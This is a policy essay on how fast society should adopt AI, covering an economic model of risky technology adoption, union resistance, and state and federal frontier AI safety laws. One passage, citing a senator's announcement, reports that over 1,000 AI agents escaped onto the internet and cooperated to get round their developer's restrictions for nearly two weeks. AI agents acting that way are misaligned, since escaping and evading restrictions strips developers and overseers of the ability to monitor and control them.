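Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology has very harmful uses. If it does, a disaster eventually reveals them, and some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so waiting lowers output but gives society information about the risk.

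A sector should switch when its yearly gain is larger than the expected loss from getting stuck. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is:

y₁ − y₀ > μ × λ × η × [y₀/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − 1)y₁/(ρ − g₁)]

- **y₀** and **y₁** are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technologies, which grow at rates **g₀** and **g₁**.
- **μ** is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and **λ** is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so.
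- **η** is the chance that the sector can't switch back.
- **δ** is the yearly harm after a disaster, as a multiple of the sector's output with the new technology. The condition applies when δ is at least 1.
- **ρ** is the rate at which people discount the future.

The term in square brackets is society's loss if the sector gets stuck. It equals the old output society gives up plus the amount by which the harm exceeds the new technology's output.

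To illustrate the model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6% or 3.8%. They also assume a 4% discount rate and a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, in which case it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

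In the slower-growing version, after 30 years without a disaster, a sector that makes 100 with the old technology could make 119.7 with the new one, a gain of 19.7 a year. The probability that a disaster is coming has fallen from 20% to 5.3%. The sector should switch if the harm would be twice its output, which gives an expected loss of 17.9, but wait if the harm would be three times its output, which raises the expected loss to 29.2.

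Applying the condition to every sector gives the share that should have switched, provided no disaster has happened:

| Years since the technology arrived | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster a technology grows, the more slowly society should adopt it after the early years. A more capable technology does more harm if it goes wrong, and a few years' delay matters less when future growth will be very high. This holds only where the potential harm exceeds the sector's output; where the harm is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

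Companies left to themselves switch too early because other people bear some of the harm. In the sector where the harm would be three times output, a company that expected to bear half of it would put its expected loss at about 12 and switch immediately, although society would be better off if it waited.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could correct this by taxing each sector for the expected harm its companies ignore. A single tax rate for all sectors often won't work, because the most harmful uses may also be the most attractive to companies. The government could instead forbid the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and let companies in other sectors decide whether to use it.

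The 40 to 60 years in the example are not a timetable for AI, since nobody knows the right values to put in the model. In the model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would make waiting less valuable. They also accept that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse directly.

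In this model, resistance improves safety only if it delays the most harmful uses, but professions delay AI where they have the most bargaining power. Suppose the harm would be 1.2 times output in insurance offices and 4.5 times output in power grid control rooms. With the slower-growing technology, insurance offices should switch after about 21 years and control rooms after about 42. If insurance clerks have a strong union and grid operators do not, resistance could lead control rooms to switch first.

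Delay is also wasted if nobody uses the time. McGuire warns that the longer the United States puts off AI policy, the more likely it is to end up with hasty rules after a crisis, which could hurt the economy and still fail to protect people. Threatened groups may also lose their ability to cause delay. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of Forethought argues that once AI can do nearly all valuable work, most people will have no labour to withhold. If that's right, unions that want lasting influence need to use their present strength to build institutions that don't depend on strikes.

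### What resistance could crowd out

Job rules might displace rules on dangerous models. A governor who has signed a dozen AI bills can claim to have dealt with AI, even if none of them concerns weapons or loss of control. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 a year before most of the job laws, so they can't have displaced it, but they could still make a stronger successor seem less urgent.

Developers might also offer the groups that stand to lose something in return for dropping their resistance, as in the vote example. SAG-AFTRA kept campaigning for SB 1047 after it had won the laws it wanted for its own members, but this is weak evidence that such groups would refuse an offer, because it is only one union and there is no sign that developers had offered it anything to stop.

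A more serious problem is that limits on public use do little about models that developers keep for themselves. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, OpenAI learned in the summer of 2026 that over 1,000 of its AI agents had got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get round its restrictions. The announcement says the company took nearly two weeks to notice. Rules requiring humans to make the decisions in nursing, teaching or law would not have applied to these agents.

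Defenders of such requirements can reply that these rules shrink the market for AI and so the money available to develop it, but the effect is probably small because most customers work in occupations without them. A better reply is that other laws can cover internal use. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. But that clause came from a frontier safety bill, and resistance from threatened professions would not have produced it.

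Finally, a patchwork of state rules may provoke Congress to override them. Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026) counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in 2026, most of them unrelated to frontier models. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told agencies to consider withholding grants from states that keep them.

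Frontier safety laws could suffer most from the reaction. The Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, would have overridden state laws on developing models while leaving much of the patchwork of state laws intact, as Goodwin notes. Laws about nurses and lecturers would probably have survived, since they govern how people use AI. So bills about jobs and chatbots could strengthen the argument for preemption and lead to frontier safety laws such as SB 53 being overridden.

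Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. Besides the 2025 vote, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes another failed attempt. Federal law might be better for safety than the state laws it replaced. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that only the federal government has the expertise and money to supervise frontier developers properly, and that it needs to start building this capacity before an emergency. Whether preemption harms safety therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws.

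### How the frontier laws compare

The main state and federal measures differ more in strength than in subject:

| Measure | Main frontier rules | Known backers and opponents | Important changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Encode, other safety groups and Anthropic for; technology trade groups against | Legislators dropped outside audits |
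| RAISE Act, New York, takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, with some power for the state to write detailed rules | Safety groups and most Democratic legislators for; technology companies and trade groups against | The final deal dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits by licensed auditors | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan for; unions, consumer groups and parts of industry against | Its sponsors turned the frontier rules into a separate bill |
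| FRONTIER Act, federal bill, July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports and audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it | Its national standard covers transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced September 2026 | A permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI until a new regulator is ready | Sen. Sanders and Rep. Casar for; their announcement names no outside groups | Not law |

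SB 53 is easy to satisfy on paper. Bullock points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

Illinois went further in 2026 by requiring independent audits. Center Forward's guide says New York requires them too, but Goodwin's later analysis treats them as Illinois's addition. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient.

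The June federal draft tried to fix this. It would have given a federal agency $100 million a year and the power to license auditors, revoke their licences and write rules on conflicts of interest. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the leading developers would have faced an audit every six months. But the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet but opposed it as written, because its preemption clause could have overridden state laws well beyond the frontier laws it was replacing.

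*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026) describes a narrower exchange, with a national standard on catastrophic risk replacing the patchwork of state rules on the same subject. Bullock had predicted that most safety advocates would accept such a swap or at least stop opposing it. Unions would lose little, because their state laws on jobs would stand, but they would also gain nothing. If the bill works as its sponsors say, the alliance between unions and safety advocates might have little effect on whether it passes.

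The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much stricter. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Companies that broke it could face the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including before release, so the bill would cover internal models, which most other rules miss.

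The bill has no clauses on jobs, and its sponsors argue for it almost entirely on the grounds that humans could lose control of AI. But its definition of superintelligence is unusually broad. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might apply this definition to models already on sale. The bill could therefore protect more office jobs than any law a union has sponsored. It has almost no chance of becoming law while Trump is president, because he opposes robust regulation.

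### Has a threatened group changed a frontier safety rule?

In their accounts of these measures, Bullock, Goodwin and Center Forward do not credit any union, profession or threatened industry with adding or removing a frontier safety clause, and neither do the sponsors in their announcements. This is only moderate evidence that no such deal happened, since one could have been made in private. Three episodes come close to being exceptions.

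The first is the change from the June draft to the FRONTIER Act. Unions were among the groups that attacked the draft's preemption clause, and the July bill seems to have a narrower one. But Representative Scott Peters, one of its sponsors, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for the improvements. Even if union pressure helped limit what the federal law would override, it did not make any test or audit stricter.

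Whistleblower protection is another candidate, as a workers' right found in several frontier bills. It helps employees of AI companies, though, and there is no sign that unions wrote it. Bullock thinks the version in the June draft was too weak to add much, since it covered only people who reported a breach of federal law. An engineer who warned the government about a dangerous but legal experiment would have had no protection.

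The conditions for ending Sanders's data centre moratorium also combine jobs with safety, since they include government approval of AI systems before release. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that union leaders have appeared beside Sanders to warn about job losses. But there is no evidence that they asked for the approval rule, and his September bill left jobs out.

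By Carpenter's standard, nobody has shown that threatened groups captured or strengthened a frontier safety rule. They have publicly supported these bills and helped protect the states' power to pass them, but the final wording depended more on what developers and governors would accept. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report covering events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. There is perhaps a 25% chance that by the end of 2028 good public evidence will show a threatened group winning or trading away a specific clause in a frontier safety rule. That chance will rise if job losses do, because developers and safety advocates will both have more reason to offer unions a deal.

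### How developers influence the rules

Research on capture in AI has mostly studied the developers. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen said that companies influence policy by setting the agenda, 13 by direct advocacy, ten by capturing academic research and nine by controlling information. The experts' main worry was that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others. The interviews record what experts believed in an earlier period of AI policy and do not measure how often capture occurs.

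Yew and Judge (2025) describe a subtler method in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. A developer can present its own safety tests and training techniques as proof that it is responsible, then encourage regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not count cases. This method would explain why the laws that passed resemble what developers already did, but legislators may simply have copied sensible practice.

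Tran and colleagues looked for capture in public comments to federal agencies, asking whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 government requests or proposals about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and mass campaigns. A language model extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

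In comments of equal length, civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. All kinds of organisation commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Ten of those 38 were businesses and 13 were civil society groups.

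This is good evidence against one form of capture in one channel. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any rule, and they stress that AI companies have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Companies that can call officials directly may not bother to cite sources in their comments.

The study is less encouraging for threatened workers. The submissions that the researchers removed included nearly identical letters from people in the animation business, who said AI companies had used their work without consent and were now taking their clients. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, by contrast, respondents valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A nurses' union that recorded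 500 mistakes made by a triage program would probably achieve more than one that sent 10,000 copies of a letter.

### Keeping the support and limiting the protection

Legislators who need a threatened group's support can still limit how far a rule protects it. Suppose a state's court interpreters want a law requiring a human interpreter at every hearing where someone doesn't speak English. Their safety argument is strong, because a mistranslated answer can send someone to prison.

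Like the railway coupler law, the interpreters' law could require a result instead of reserving the job for humans. If reviewers found that human interpreters made serious errors in three out of 100 hearings, the law would bar an AI system that made them in six, but could allow one that later got down to two. This would protect the interpreters' jobs only as long as their warning about AI errors remained true.

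Someone independent has to do the counting. Reviewers paid by the software company might be too lenient, as Bullock worries, and reviewers chosen by the interpreters' union would be biased against the software. The courts could pick bilingual reviewers at random and pay them from a fee on every hearing. They would also have to suspend any software that failed, since an audit with no consequences would repeat the weakness of the June federal draft.

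An expiry date matters because few politicians willingly repeal a rule that a profession likes. The requirement for a human interpreter could lapse after three years unless the reviewers' latest figures still supported it. If they didn't, the interpreters would lobby for renewal, but they would have to argue against published results.

Expiry dates are riskier for frontier safety rules, because developers would only need to block the renewal. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also supports caution. In it, the ideal tax on a risky technology eventually falls to zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves (λ > g₁). If the technology improves faster than people learn, the tax should keep rising. Frontier rules should therefore stay in force while regulators review them regularly. An end date is better suited to preemption. The June draft would have overridden state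 laws for three years, after which states could have acted again if the federal system had failed.

The interpreters will still lose income if the software improves, but the state can compensate them separately. McGuire would pair such support with taxes that capture part of AI's gains. If interpreters cost the state $10 million a year and the software would cost $2 million, the state could promise them $3 million a year for five years and still save $5 million a year. It could put the full $15 million into a trust before the first court switches to the software, so that a later government couldn't cancel the payments.

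The payments should not depend on the reviewers' safety findings. Interpreters would have a reason to understate the software's mistakes if they were paid only when it passed, and to exaggerate them if they were paid only while it failed. A fixed payment to anyone who loses work, whatever the cause, leaves interpreters freer to report what they see in court.

A profession with a secure veto, such as nursing, may refuse a deal that offers a temporary rule and a cash payment, because it would be worse off. Translators and junior programmers would gladly accept such a deal, but legislators would have to offer it voluntarily.
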